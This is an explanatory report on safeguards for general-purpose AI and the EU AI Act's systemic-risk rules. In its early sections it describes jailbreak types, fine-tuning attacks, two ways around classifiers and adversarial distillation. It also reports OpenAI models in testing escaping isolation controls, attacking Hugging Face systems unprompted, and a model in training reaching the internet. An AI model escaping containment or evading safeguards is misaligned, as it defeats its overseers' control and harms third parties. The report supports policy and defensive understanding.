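# Robust Safety Mechanisms for General-Purpose AI with Systemic Risk: What the Term Covers and What Evidence Would Show They Work

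## General-purpose models and the safeguards placed around them

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. EU law classifies the most capable ones as carrying "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm that comes with their capabilities, and requires their providers to reduce it. Safeguards, or safety mechanisms, are the measures providers take to make dangerous behaviour or use less likely or less harmful. Some change the model itself, some are software placed around it, and some are rules about who may use it for what. Researchers and companies disagree about how well these measures can hold up when someone is trying to defeat them.

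### How a model is made

Developers build a general-purpose model by training a neural network, not by writing out the model's behaviour line by line. A neural network is a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights effectively has the model.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis by more than 100 experts, describes the development of general-purpose models in stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of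 millions of dollars. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about chemistry, programming, law and many other subjects, but it does not reliably follow instructions and has no built-in way to tell which requests to refuse.

Further training supplies both. Developers give the model examples of good answers to imitate. They also ask people which of several answers is best and reward the model for producing the preferred kind. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, they reward correct answers directly. Any further training that changes a finished model's behaviour is called fine-tuning. Developers use it to make models safe, but other people can use it to undo that safety training.

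The developer then builds the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. More and more of these products are agents, in which software around the model lets it browse, run code, keep notes and pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Safeguards for an agent have to cover harm it does directly, such as deleting files or breaking into a server, as well as harmful answers it gives people.

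### How a model reaches its users

A provider can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let people send requests through an app or a programming interface that connects to other software. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a copy on those servers. Under this arrangement, the provider can monitor requests, change filters quickly and close accounts.

The alternative is to publish the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, run it on their own machines and modify it. This lets research groups without hundreds of millions of dollars study a strong model, hospitals keep patient data in-house, and speakers of a small language adapt the model to it. But the release is irreversible. A hosting site can take the files down, but people who saved copies still have them, and the developer cannot make them install a fix. Bengio and colleagues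 estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks, so a dangerous capability that a provider's filters block today may be available for download fairly soon.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI favour keeping frontier models closed, while NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models, favour openness. However, OpenAI published the weights of two smaller models in August 2025.

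### Why the same model is useful and dangerous

The dangerous and useful abilities of general-purpose models mostly overlap. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives two examples: a model that helps defenders find flaws in software can help an attacker exploit them, and a model that assists biological research could help someone develop a harmful pathogen. Two people may even make the same request, word for word, for different purposes.

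The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, writes in its report on safeguards that a model may put together a dangerous ability from harmless parts, for instance by combining general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques. Removing every topic with a conceivable harmful use would make the model a poor tool for medicine, science and security, and might still not remove the danger.

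### The safeguards, by the point at which they act

The earliest place to intervene is the training data. A developer can filter out, for example, documents on making pathogens more dangerous, so that the model never learns their contents and an attacker has little to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on open-weight models, using questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological threats. The filtered models resisted deliberate retraining for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge either. However, filtering does not stop a user who already has a missing document from pasting it into the conversation.

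The next safeguard is training the model to refuse. Developers fine-tune it on examples of declining harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Nearly every chatbot has had some form of this training, and it stops many casual attempts. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that current methods change surface behaviour but leave the underlying capability in place. If developers train too hard for refusal, the model also starts to decline legitimate medical questions.

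A classifier is a separate model that reads the main model's inputs or outputs while it is in use and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-known example. The company wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, generated artificial training examples from them, and trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers as the main model produces them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a follow-up paper, describes two ways to get around that design. An attacker can scatter the pieces of a harmful request through a harmless-looking text, or have the model disguise its answer so that a classifier reading only the answer cannot interpret it. A probe uses less computation than a classifier. It is a small program that looks for warning patterns in the main model's internal computations rather than its words.

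Limits on access predate AI and work much as they do in other fields. A provider might give verified vaccine researchers a version of a model that discusses pathogens more freely than the one available to everyone else. A developer can also limit the model's own access by running an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with little or no connection to the outside, or by requiring a person's approval before the agent executes code. Users will tolerate fewer of these restrictions as an agent has to do more in the real world.

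Providers monitor use for patterns that a check on a single message would miss. A long series of questions from one account, each about a step in the same procedure, might indicate misuse even though one question about a chemical supplier would mean little. Providers can then warn the user, pass the case to a human reviewer or close the account. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) list loss of access among the penalties for getting round its safeguards. For agents, monitoring covers actions such as network connections and file changes, and often the reasoning the model writes as it works. Monitoring requires keeping records of what people do, which reduces their privacy, and a patient attacker can spread the work over several accounts to make the pattern harder to detect.

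The last kind of safeguard stops a model when the others have failed. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for its research computers (Raj 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Every research job gets an identity number, and each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that number still has permission. If a monitor finds a problem, it has the number cancelled, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself breaks down, every request fails, so the models stop rather than run unchecked. Stopping a model is only useful if someone notices the problem in time, and it does nothing about copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines.

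Nearly all providers layer these safeguards, a practice they call defence in depth, and choose the mix according to how they release the model.

### Misuse and misbehaviour

Safeguards face two dangers. A person may use the model to do harm, or the model may do something harmful that neither its developer nor its user asked for. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call these misuse and misalignment, and distinguish them by who the adversary is. The adversary in misuse is the user, while in misalignment it is the AI system, which "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent. They use "knowingly" very loosely, so that it covers, for example, a bias that training has instilled. Plain mistakes, such as an agent overloading a power line because it lacked the maintenance record, fall outside both categories,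 and they expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most of those.

Until July 2026, the second danger was mainly a matter of theory and small experiments. That month, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards deliberately reduced for the purpose. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face, which nobody had instructed them to target. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in a network setting to get limited internet access. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

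A safeguard can work well against one of these dangers and be nearly useless against the other. A prompt filter is meant to catch harmful requests, but in the Hugging Face case no one had requested an attack on Hugging Face. Refusal training works only if the model has learned what it was taught, which is in doubt when a model misbehaves. Shah and colleagues therefore propose a second line of defence that treats the model as a company would treat an employee it cannot trust, with restricted permissions and close monitoring. The sandbox is part of that second line. However, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that, after July, OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. The company now monitors all internal uses in which a model has tools.

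### Jailbreaks, fine-tuning and open weights

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It exploits a conflict in the model's training, which teaches it both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists the common types: wrapping the request in a role-play, hiding it in code or odd spelling, and starting with harmless questions, then moving gradually towards the goal. The worst type is the universal jailbreak, which works on nearly all requests of a given kind. Once one person finds it, anyone who hears of it can use it.

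The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked four widely used chatbots for help with planning attacks, using the versions available to consumers in spring 2026. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*, all four refused at first, but each produced a plan in under 12 hours once investigators used known jailbreak techniques. The test covered only two scenarios, and the chatbots' makers have since replaced the models, so the results don't give a failure rate for current systems. They do show that an initial refusal is weak evidence that a model's safeguards will hold.

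Fine-tuning is a more thorough attack than prompting because it changes the model itself. The attacker trains the model on examples of compliance until it stops refusing, which costs little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes early results in which one team removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing, and another needed only about a hundred examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are still enough.

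Researchers have used fine-tuning to strip the safeguards from closed models too, where the provider sells fine-tuning as a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues from this that restricting open weights is misdirected, but a provider of a closed model can inspect the training data a customer uploads, test the model again afterwards and withdraw it. With published weights, none of these checks exists, attackers can try as often as they like unobserved, and any classifier or account monitor the developer ran is absent. The only safeguards left are those the developer built into the weights, which is why results on filtered training data get so much attention.

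People can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without any of its safeguards by collecting its answers and training a second model on them, a method called adversarial distillation.

### The question

Showing that these safeguards are robust, meaning that they still work when someone or something works against them, is at least as hard as making them robust. A safeguard that has survived every test so far may have faced only weak attackers. Industries such as aviation use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for AI, something it is still working towards.

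There are four main views on safeguards. Many developers think that enough layers of imperfect safeguards can make serious harm so difficult to cause that the remaining risk is acceptable. Others think no safeguard can be fully robust, because attackers have kept finding ways past each new defence. A third group would accept only a guarantee, either a proof of safety or a proven limit on the probability of harm. A fourth thinks the protection that matters must come from outside the model, for example from companies screening orders for synthetic DNA or from software owners patching their systems before an attack.

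## How EU policy defines systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". The term's definition therefore determines which companies must build safeguards and which harms those safeguards must prevent.

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 had no category for general-purpose models with systemic risk. It regulated uses of AI, with strict rules for a system that screens job applicants but not for a spam filter. This scheme didn't suit models that could end up in thousands of different products. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, traces how member states and the European Parliament added rules for such models between late 2021 and December 2023. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which had lobbied for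 these rules. Under the final text, every provider of a general-purpose model has duties on documentation, copyright and training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test those models against attack, report serious incidents and protect them from theft and intrusion.

### The three conditions

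Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind providers but form the basis for enforcement, confirm that this relative standard will change as models improve. In principle, a model could fall below it without changing, because competitors had overtaken it.

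The words "specific to" are harder to interpret. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, discuss three readings. If a whole category of risk had to be unique to the most advanced models, hardly anything would qualify, since older models can give some help with cyberattacks or bioterrorism. If the risk only had to arise from something advanced models can do, such as writing text, almost any harm would qualify, including invented facts and discrimination. Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be about that broad, but they conclude that it supports a third reading, based on the level of risk, in which the probability and severity of harm, taken together, must be significantly higher with the most advanced models than with lesser ones.

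The argument that systemic risks must come from high-impact capabilities rests mainly on recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, which describes systemic risk as increasing with a model's capabilities. Article 51 also uses benchmarks and training computation to identify high-impact capabilities, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough to make a risk systemic. The argument is persuasive, but it has the odd result that a very serious danger is not systemic if an older model poses just as much of it.

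The impact on the Union market can come from a model's reach, meaning how widely people use it, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because foreseeable harm is enough, a provider cannot wait for harm to occur before acting. The reference to the market is a little strange in a clause about public health and rights. Hacker and colleagues suggest that it stems from the Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise rules for its internal market. A purely commercial reading would leave out much of the damage AI might do to elections or equal treatment. They prefer to treat the rights that EU law protects as part of the market it creates, but admit that the wording does not settle the matter.

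The value chain consists of the companies that build on a model, the companies that build on their products, and so on down to the end user. A fault in a widely used model can appear in hundreds of products at once.

### Which models the law covers

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by technical methods such as benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement.

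To make the capabilities test easier to apply, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, and 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. According to recital 111, the total includes computation used for all activities meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, generating artificial data and fine-tuning. Computation is only one of the relevant approximations for capability, according to the same recital. Its advantage is that developers know roughly how much they will use before they start. They should estimate the total before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if the model will cross the threshold.

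The Commission designates models using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and individual users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission notes in preliminary guidance on AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations could therefore still enter the category if it powered very capable agents.

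### How a provider can contest the presumption

When a provider notifies the European Commission, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider bears the burden of proof. It would most naturally argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones despite the computation used to train it. It would support this with benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, and with details of the model's design and training data. The Commission also considers how far the model's training computation exceeds the threshold.

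The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

In the Commission's view, a highly capable model with effective filters still poses systemic risk, and the filters count only towards the provider's duty to reduce that risk. Hacker and colleagues argue instead that a model falls into the systemic-risk category only if it actually exhibits systemic risk as well as high-impact capabilities, and they mention near-perfect guardrails as a reason why it might not. Whichever is the better reading of the Act, the Commission's position is the safer policy. If a provider could take a model out of the category by showing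 that its safeguards worked, it would no longer have to keep testing them, and the category's rules would no longer apply if someone discovered a jailbreak a month later.

### Whether the threshold is out of date

The threshold reflects the technology of 2023. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to exceed it in the following months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, supported a revision together with a mechanism for rebuttal.

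Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a model below the threshold may be as capable as one above it. Hacker and colleagues add that a smaller system embedded in critical infrastructure might do more damage than a large model that few people rely on. Raising the threshold would spare some large, fairly harmless models but let through more small, dangerous ones. Better benchmarks would help identify both, and the Act allows the Commission to add them.

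The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a secondary measure that does not reopen the whole law. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have done so. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, did not change the figure, and the Commission's *Article 51* page still listed 10²⁵ in late November.

Regulators also depend on providers to count and declare their own computation. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check these declarations.

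### The list in the Code of Practice

The definition in Article 3(65) is too general for an engineer to work out what to test from it. Appendix 1 of the safety and security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) gives a procedure for applying it.

A provider that has signed the Code starts by listing risks of five types, based on the harms in Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a very broad set of examples, including major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of privacy, harm to the environment, harm to animals and concentration of power.

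The provider then analyses the nature of each risk. Three characteristics are essential, and they repeat the conditions of Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market and can propagate at scale across the value chain. Six more are "contributing" characteristics, which support the case for calling a risk systemic:

- The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
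- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than people can respond.
- It can trigger other risks or a chain reaction.
- The damage is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The provider also looks at where a risk might come from. The Code's list of sources includes capabilities such as long-term planning, tendencies such as resisting changes to its goals, and circumstances such as access to tools and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails". Weak safeguards are therefore a source of systemic risk under the Code.

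Providers must assess four risks regardless of the results of this analysis. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk covers attacks and accidents, including making weapons much easier to obtain or more destructive. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example when a model finds software flaws and writes programs to exploit them. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

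### Example: help with a biological weapon

Suppose a new model can guide someone with little laboratory experience through making a dangerous pathogen. To decide whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, the provider would compare the model with less advanced ones. If only the new model can get the person past a difficult step, the additional risk comes from its capabilities. If an older model that anyone can download gives the same help, the additional risk is small and would not count as systemic on the reading that Hacker and colleagues favour.

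An outbreak would clearly affect the Union market, because it would harm public health and would probably disrupt trade, travel and work across several countries. This harm is reasonably foreseeable, so it counts even if nobody has attempted an attack.

Propagation here refers to the spread of the model through products, not the spread of the disease. If a hundred companies build on the model, a jailbreak that works on it may work in many of their products. If the provider publishes the weights, every copy has the capability. Several contributing characteristics also apply, since a small group could cause the harm and nobody could undo the deaths.

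This reasoning matters for providers that have not signed the Code, and for risks that are not on the Code's compulsory list. Signatories must already consider biological weapons, which are on that list.

### ESM3, a biology model that may fall outside the law

ESM3 is a family of AI models for designing proteins. A user enters some information about a protein, such as part of its sequence, its shape or the job it should do, and the model predicts the rest. This can help researchers design vaccines and treatments. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that it could also help someone design a weapon. They divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent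 and turning it into a weapon.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on documentation, and no experiment has confirmed them. Qureshi and colleagues cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much real-world risk. Someone with a promising protein design still has to get materials, work in a laboratory and avoid detection.

Even if the danger were certain, ESM3 could be classified as having systemic risk only if it were a general-purpose model. Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. The practical test in the European Commission's guidelines is whether training used more than 10²³ operations and whether the model can generate language, or produce images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, which are not among those outputs. The guidelines also give weather models and models of physical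 systems as examples that fall outside the category when they can do only a narrow set of tasks.

Other arguments favour counting ESM3 as a general-purpose model. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, counts as general, and the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, which Qureshi and colleagues take as a sign that legislators had biology models in mind. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot could also accept biological sequences. A more promising argument relies on the guidelines' exception for models that fail the practical test but are still unusually general. That argument would depend on whether designing many kinds of protein counts as a wide range of tasks or as one task.

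Qureshi and colleagues also write, probably mistakenly, that even the smallest ESM3 passes the computation test, with 1.07×10²⁴ operations. They give its training data as 771 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on that data would use about 6.5×10²¹ operations, well below the 10²³ threshold. The larger number probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the small version fails both parts of the Commission's test, although anyone can download it, while the larger versions are available only through an interface with safety filtering.

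Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies. The Commission could interpret "generality" broadly and designate ESM3, or it could rewrite the guidelines to cover models that are general within one field. Legislators could amend the Act so that a model can be classified as posing systemic risk without being general-purpose. The EU could also use other laws, such as its export controls on technology with military uses. The researchers prefer combining designation with new guidelines, which would be quick. Only an amendment would remove the underlying problem, which is that a model must qualify as general-purpose before the Act considers how dangerous it is.

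### The dispute over scope

During the negotiations over the Code, participants disagreed about what "systemic risk" should cover. According to Hacker and colleagues, one camp wanted to concentrate on extreme harm to society, including threats to human existence, and another wanted to give equal weight to risks to fundamental rights.

Extreme harms are the most closely tied to advanced capabilities, as Article 3(65) requires. There are also few of them, so a provider can estimate the cost of compliance. A broader duty to prevent every large-scale violation of rights is hard to plan for and check. Supporters of the broader view could reply that discrimination and false information are more likely to do harm now, and already affect many vulnerable people.

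The Code's treatment of fundamental rights is a compromise. They are one of the five types of risk that a signatory must consider when it makes its list of risks. But they are not one of the four compulsory risks, which cover them only as something that manipulation might damage. Hacker and colleagues call this a gap. They doubt that providers or the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them, will pay much attention to discrimination when the Code so strongly emphasizes the four compulsory risks.

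The Act's wording makes their doubt more reasonable. Suppose a model that ranks job applications consistently places women lower. This serious harm could spread through hundreds of recruitment products. But if an older model is at least as biased, the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, and a provider could drop it from its list. Hacker and colleagues give real cases of harm from ordinary models, such as image generators that make fake nude pictures of real people.

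They propose separating two questions that the Act combines: which risks are systemic, and which providers should have to manage them. Legislators could then recognise that small models also cause large-scale harm, yet still limit the duties to large providers for reasons of cost and enforcement. This would be clearer than the present text, but it would not by itself protect anyone from a biased small model, because the model's provider would still have no duty to assess systemic risk.

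The narrow list is easier to defend if other rules cover the risks it omits. The Act's rules on high-risk uses apply to recruitment, for instance, but the rules for uses listed in Annex III will apply only from December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. The scope of enforcement may widen before then. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the panel's November 2026 topics as the four compulsory risks, evaluation methods and "socio-technical risks", a broad term that could include discrimination.

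### Systemic risk in other fields

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the danger that a whole system will break down. In the bank runs of the 1930s, local bank failures set off others across the financial system. EU financial law defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. The risk depends on the links between institutions, so a bank can be a danger because of its connections even if nothing else about it is unusual.

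The AI Act defines systemic risk mainly by the capabilities of a single model. A terrorist who uses one chatbot to make a weapon poses a systemic risk under the Act, even though no failure has spread from one AI company to another. Many banks might use similar models that all make the same mistake during a market panic. This would be a classic systemic risk in finance, but it might fall outside the Act if none of the models were advanced. Hacker and colleagues consider this a serious weakness. They want the law to cover risks from several models failing together and from models built into platforms and public institutions.

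The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, takes a third approach. It requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess a list of risks: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to public health and minors. It doesn't define systemic risk in general. Because the list includes fundamental rights, they have a much firmer place in this law than in the Code. A platform qualifies by its size, regardless of how old its technology is or whether it has a separate effect on the market.

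The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 uses "systemic risk" in almost the opposite way to the Code. It applies the term to the effects of widespread adoption on jobs and on people's autonomy. It classes biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. All four of the Code's compulsory risks therefore fall outside the report's definition, so a claim about "systemic risk" in one document often does not apply in the other.

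### What the definition changes for safeguards

Most of the safeguards that companies have built suit the four compulsory risks. A classifier can look for instructions on making a pathogen, and account monitoring can pick up someone preparing a cyberattack. Discrimination needs different tools because each ranking of a job applicant may look reasonable even when thousands of them together show bias. A classifier that reads one answer at a time will miss this. The provider would have to compare results between groups, adjust the training and get data from the companies that use its model. If the EU gave fundamental rights equal weight, providers would have to do this work as well.

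Including loss of control as a systemic risk affects safeguard design most, because measures aimed at users are then not enough. The provider also has to restrict and monitor the model itself and have a reliable way to shut it down.

Providers must start assessing and reducing systemic risk before release, from the beginning of a model's main pre-training run, which the European Commission treats as the start of the model's life. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also covers versions of the most advanced models that have few or no safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face came from models in internal testing, so a provider that protected only its public product would have missed that danger.

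The comparison with less advanced models could weaken the duty over time. As open-weight models catch up, a provider could argue that its model adds little to what people can already download, and that strict safeguards would therefore achieve nothing. A signatory of the Code must still assess the four compulsory risks. A provider that has not signed could make this argument more easily, particularly if its model is no longer among the most advanced.

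## What counts as a robust safety mechanism

The AI Act requires providers to reduce systemic risk, but it does not define a robust safety mechanism or set the level of protection such a mechanism must provide. People use "robust" for at least three different claims, and a safeguard can meet one but fail the others.

### Three meanings of "robust"

The strictest claim is that a safeguard is unbreakable, meaning it never fails, whatever anyone tries. One successful attack refutes this claim, but no number of failed attacks can prove it, because there are always attacks nobody has tried. Only a mathematical proof could establish it, and the proof would hold only under its assumptions.

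A safeguard is hard to break if a specified type of attacker would need more than a stated amount of effort to defeat it. Manufacturers rate safes this way, by how many minutes a safe withstands an expert with a given set of tools. Others can check a similar claim about an AI safeguard only if the provider specifies who the attackers are, what they know about the defence, what access they have, how much time and money they can spend, and what counts as success.

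A safeguard is durable if it keeps working after someone modifies the model or puts it to a new use. The change may be well-intentioned. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes might accidentally weaken the model's refusals. Durability is also a matter of degree. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood a specific amount of retraining but might not withstand more.

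### A biology classifier under each meaning

Suppose a provider keeps a model on its own servers and uses a classifier to block questions and answers that would help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

Attackers can get past the classifier. A provider can train it to recognise the two attacks described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but can't list every other way of phrasing a question. If the classifier blocked everything that mentions a virus, vaccine researchers would lose a useful tool, and an attacker could still avoid the word.

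Whether the classifier is hard to break depends on which attacker the provider has in mind and how much effort it assumes that attacker will make. Suppose the provider hires several biologists and explains the classifier to them, and none of them finds a universal jailbreak in 500 hours of work. This is decent evidence that the classifier would resist small groups with similar skills, but much weaker evidence that it would resist a government laboratory with a hundred staff, or someone who has another AI model search for jailbreaks day and night.

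The average effort per attacker also falls after the first success. If one person spends 500 hours finding a universal jailbreak and 100 people use it before the provider fixes it, the average is five hours each. How quickly the provider fixes a jailbreak therefore matters as well as how hard it is to find. The Government Accountability Office's test of four chatbots shows that little effort may be enough when investigators start from known techniques.

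The classifier's durability depends on who controls the computer it runs on. If a customer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the provider's servers, the classifier still checks every answer, so it remains mostly effective unless the customer teaches the model to encode its answers. If the provider publishes the weights, an attacker can run the model without the classifier. New uses of the model can also make the classifier less effective. An agent that designs proteins or controls laboratory equipment may do something dangerous through computer code or genetic sequences, which a classifier trained on ordinary questions and answers may not recognise.

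Filtering the training data has nearly the opposite strengths. It still works after the weights are published, but it fails when a user supplies the missing document. A regulator therefore learns very little if either safeguard is called "robust" without further detail.

### Article 55 and Measure 5.1

Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the additional duties for providers of models with systemic risk, including duties on testing, incident reporting and security. Providers must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. The Article does not set a standard for how well the mitigation has to work.

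The nearest thing to an official test is Measure 5.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts. It requires safeguards to be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking. The provider must also take into account how it releases and distributes the model.

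The word "sufficiently" strongly suggests that safeguards need not be unbreakable. The mention of jailbreaking suggests that they should be hard to break, and the mention of fine-tuning suggests that they should survive changes to the model. The reference to release means that the importance of each property depends on how the provider releases the model. The biology classifier could provide substantial protection if the provider keeps the model on its own servers, but almost none if the provider publishes the weights.

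Measure 5.1 lists eight examples of safeguards:

- Filtering and cleaning the training data. The Code's example is data that might teach a model to misrepresent its own reasoning.
- Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, which includes the biology classifier.
- Changing the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests.
- Staging access, by starting with vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, or holding back the weights at first.
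- Offering tools with which other people can reduce the risks.
- Techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about what the model will do.
- Techniques for making groups of interacting agents safer, such as identifiers for models and special communication protocols.
- Emerging methods, such as ways to make a model's written reasoning more transparent or to stop a model from undermining its other safeguards.

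None of these is compulsory, and the Code does not rank them. Filters and refusal training are in daily use, while quantitative guarantees are still mainly a research aim. Samwald and colleagues also encourage providers to develop more precise safeguards, such as ones that reduce biological risk while preserving most of a model's value for medicine.

### How a provider decides whether the risk is acceptable

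Under the Code, safeguards must keep systemic risk at an acceptable level. Commitment 4 sets out how to decide what is acceptable. Suppose the provider with the biology classifier has signed the Code.

The provider starts by dividing the risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and must describe what a model can do, though they may also cover its tendencies or an estimate of the risk. For biological weapons, the provider might put a model that explains textbook microbiology in a low tier, one that gets a beginner past a difficult laboratory step in a middle tier, and one that helps an expert design a new pathogen in a high tier. At least one tier must be above the one the current model has reached, and the provider must estimate when a future model will reach it. Providers may use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, except for the Code's four compulsory risks.

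The provider then works out what safeguards each tier requires and explains why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. At this stage, the classifier may make a model in the middle tier safe enough to release, but it does not move the model to a lower tier, because the underlying ability is still there.

Next, the provider assesses the actual model and adds a safety margin, just as engineers design a bridge to carry more than the heaviest load they expect because their estimates may be wrong and steel weakens with age. The Code requires the margin to allow for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment. The assessment may have missed some of what the model can already do. Someone, or the model itself, may get around the safeguards or switch them off. A provider whose testers failed to break the classifier in 500 hours might therefore plan as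 if a real attacker could do it in 200.

Finally, the provider decides whether to proceed. It may develop, release or use the model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, both individually and together. If it does not, or if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must act before going further. This may mean keeping the model off the market, restricting it, or withdrawing or recalling it. The provider then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Measure 4.2 makes no exception for providers whose competitors have already released an equally dangerous model.

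A provider that has installed the best classifier in the industry has still not met its duty if the remaining risk is too high. It has to wait or find another way to reduce the risk.

### What a provider must report about a safeguard's limits

The provider explains its reasoning in a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the day of release. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes the provider is acting in good faith, but the provider must still send the main justification at once.

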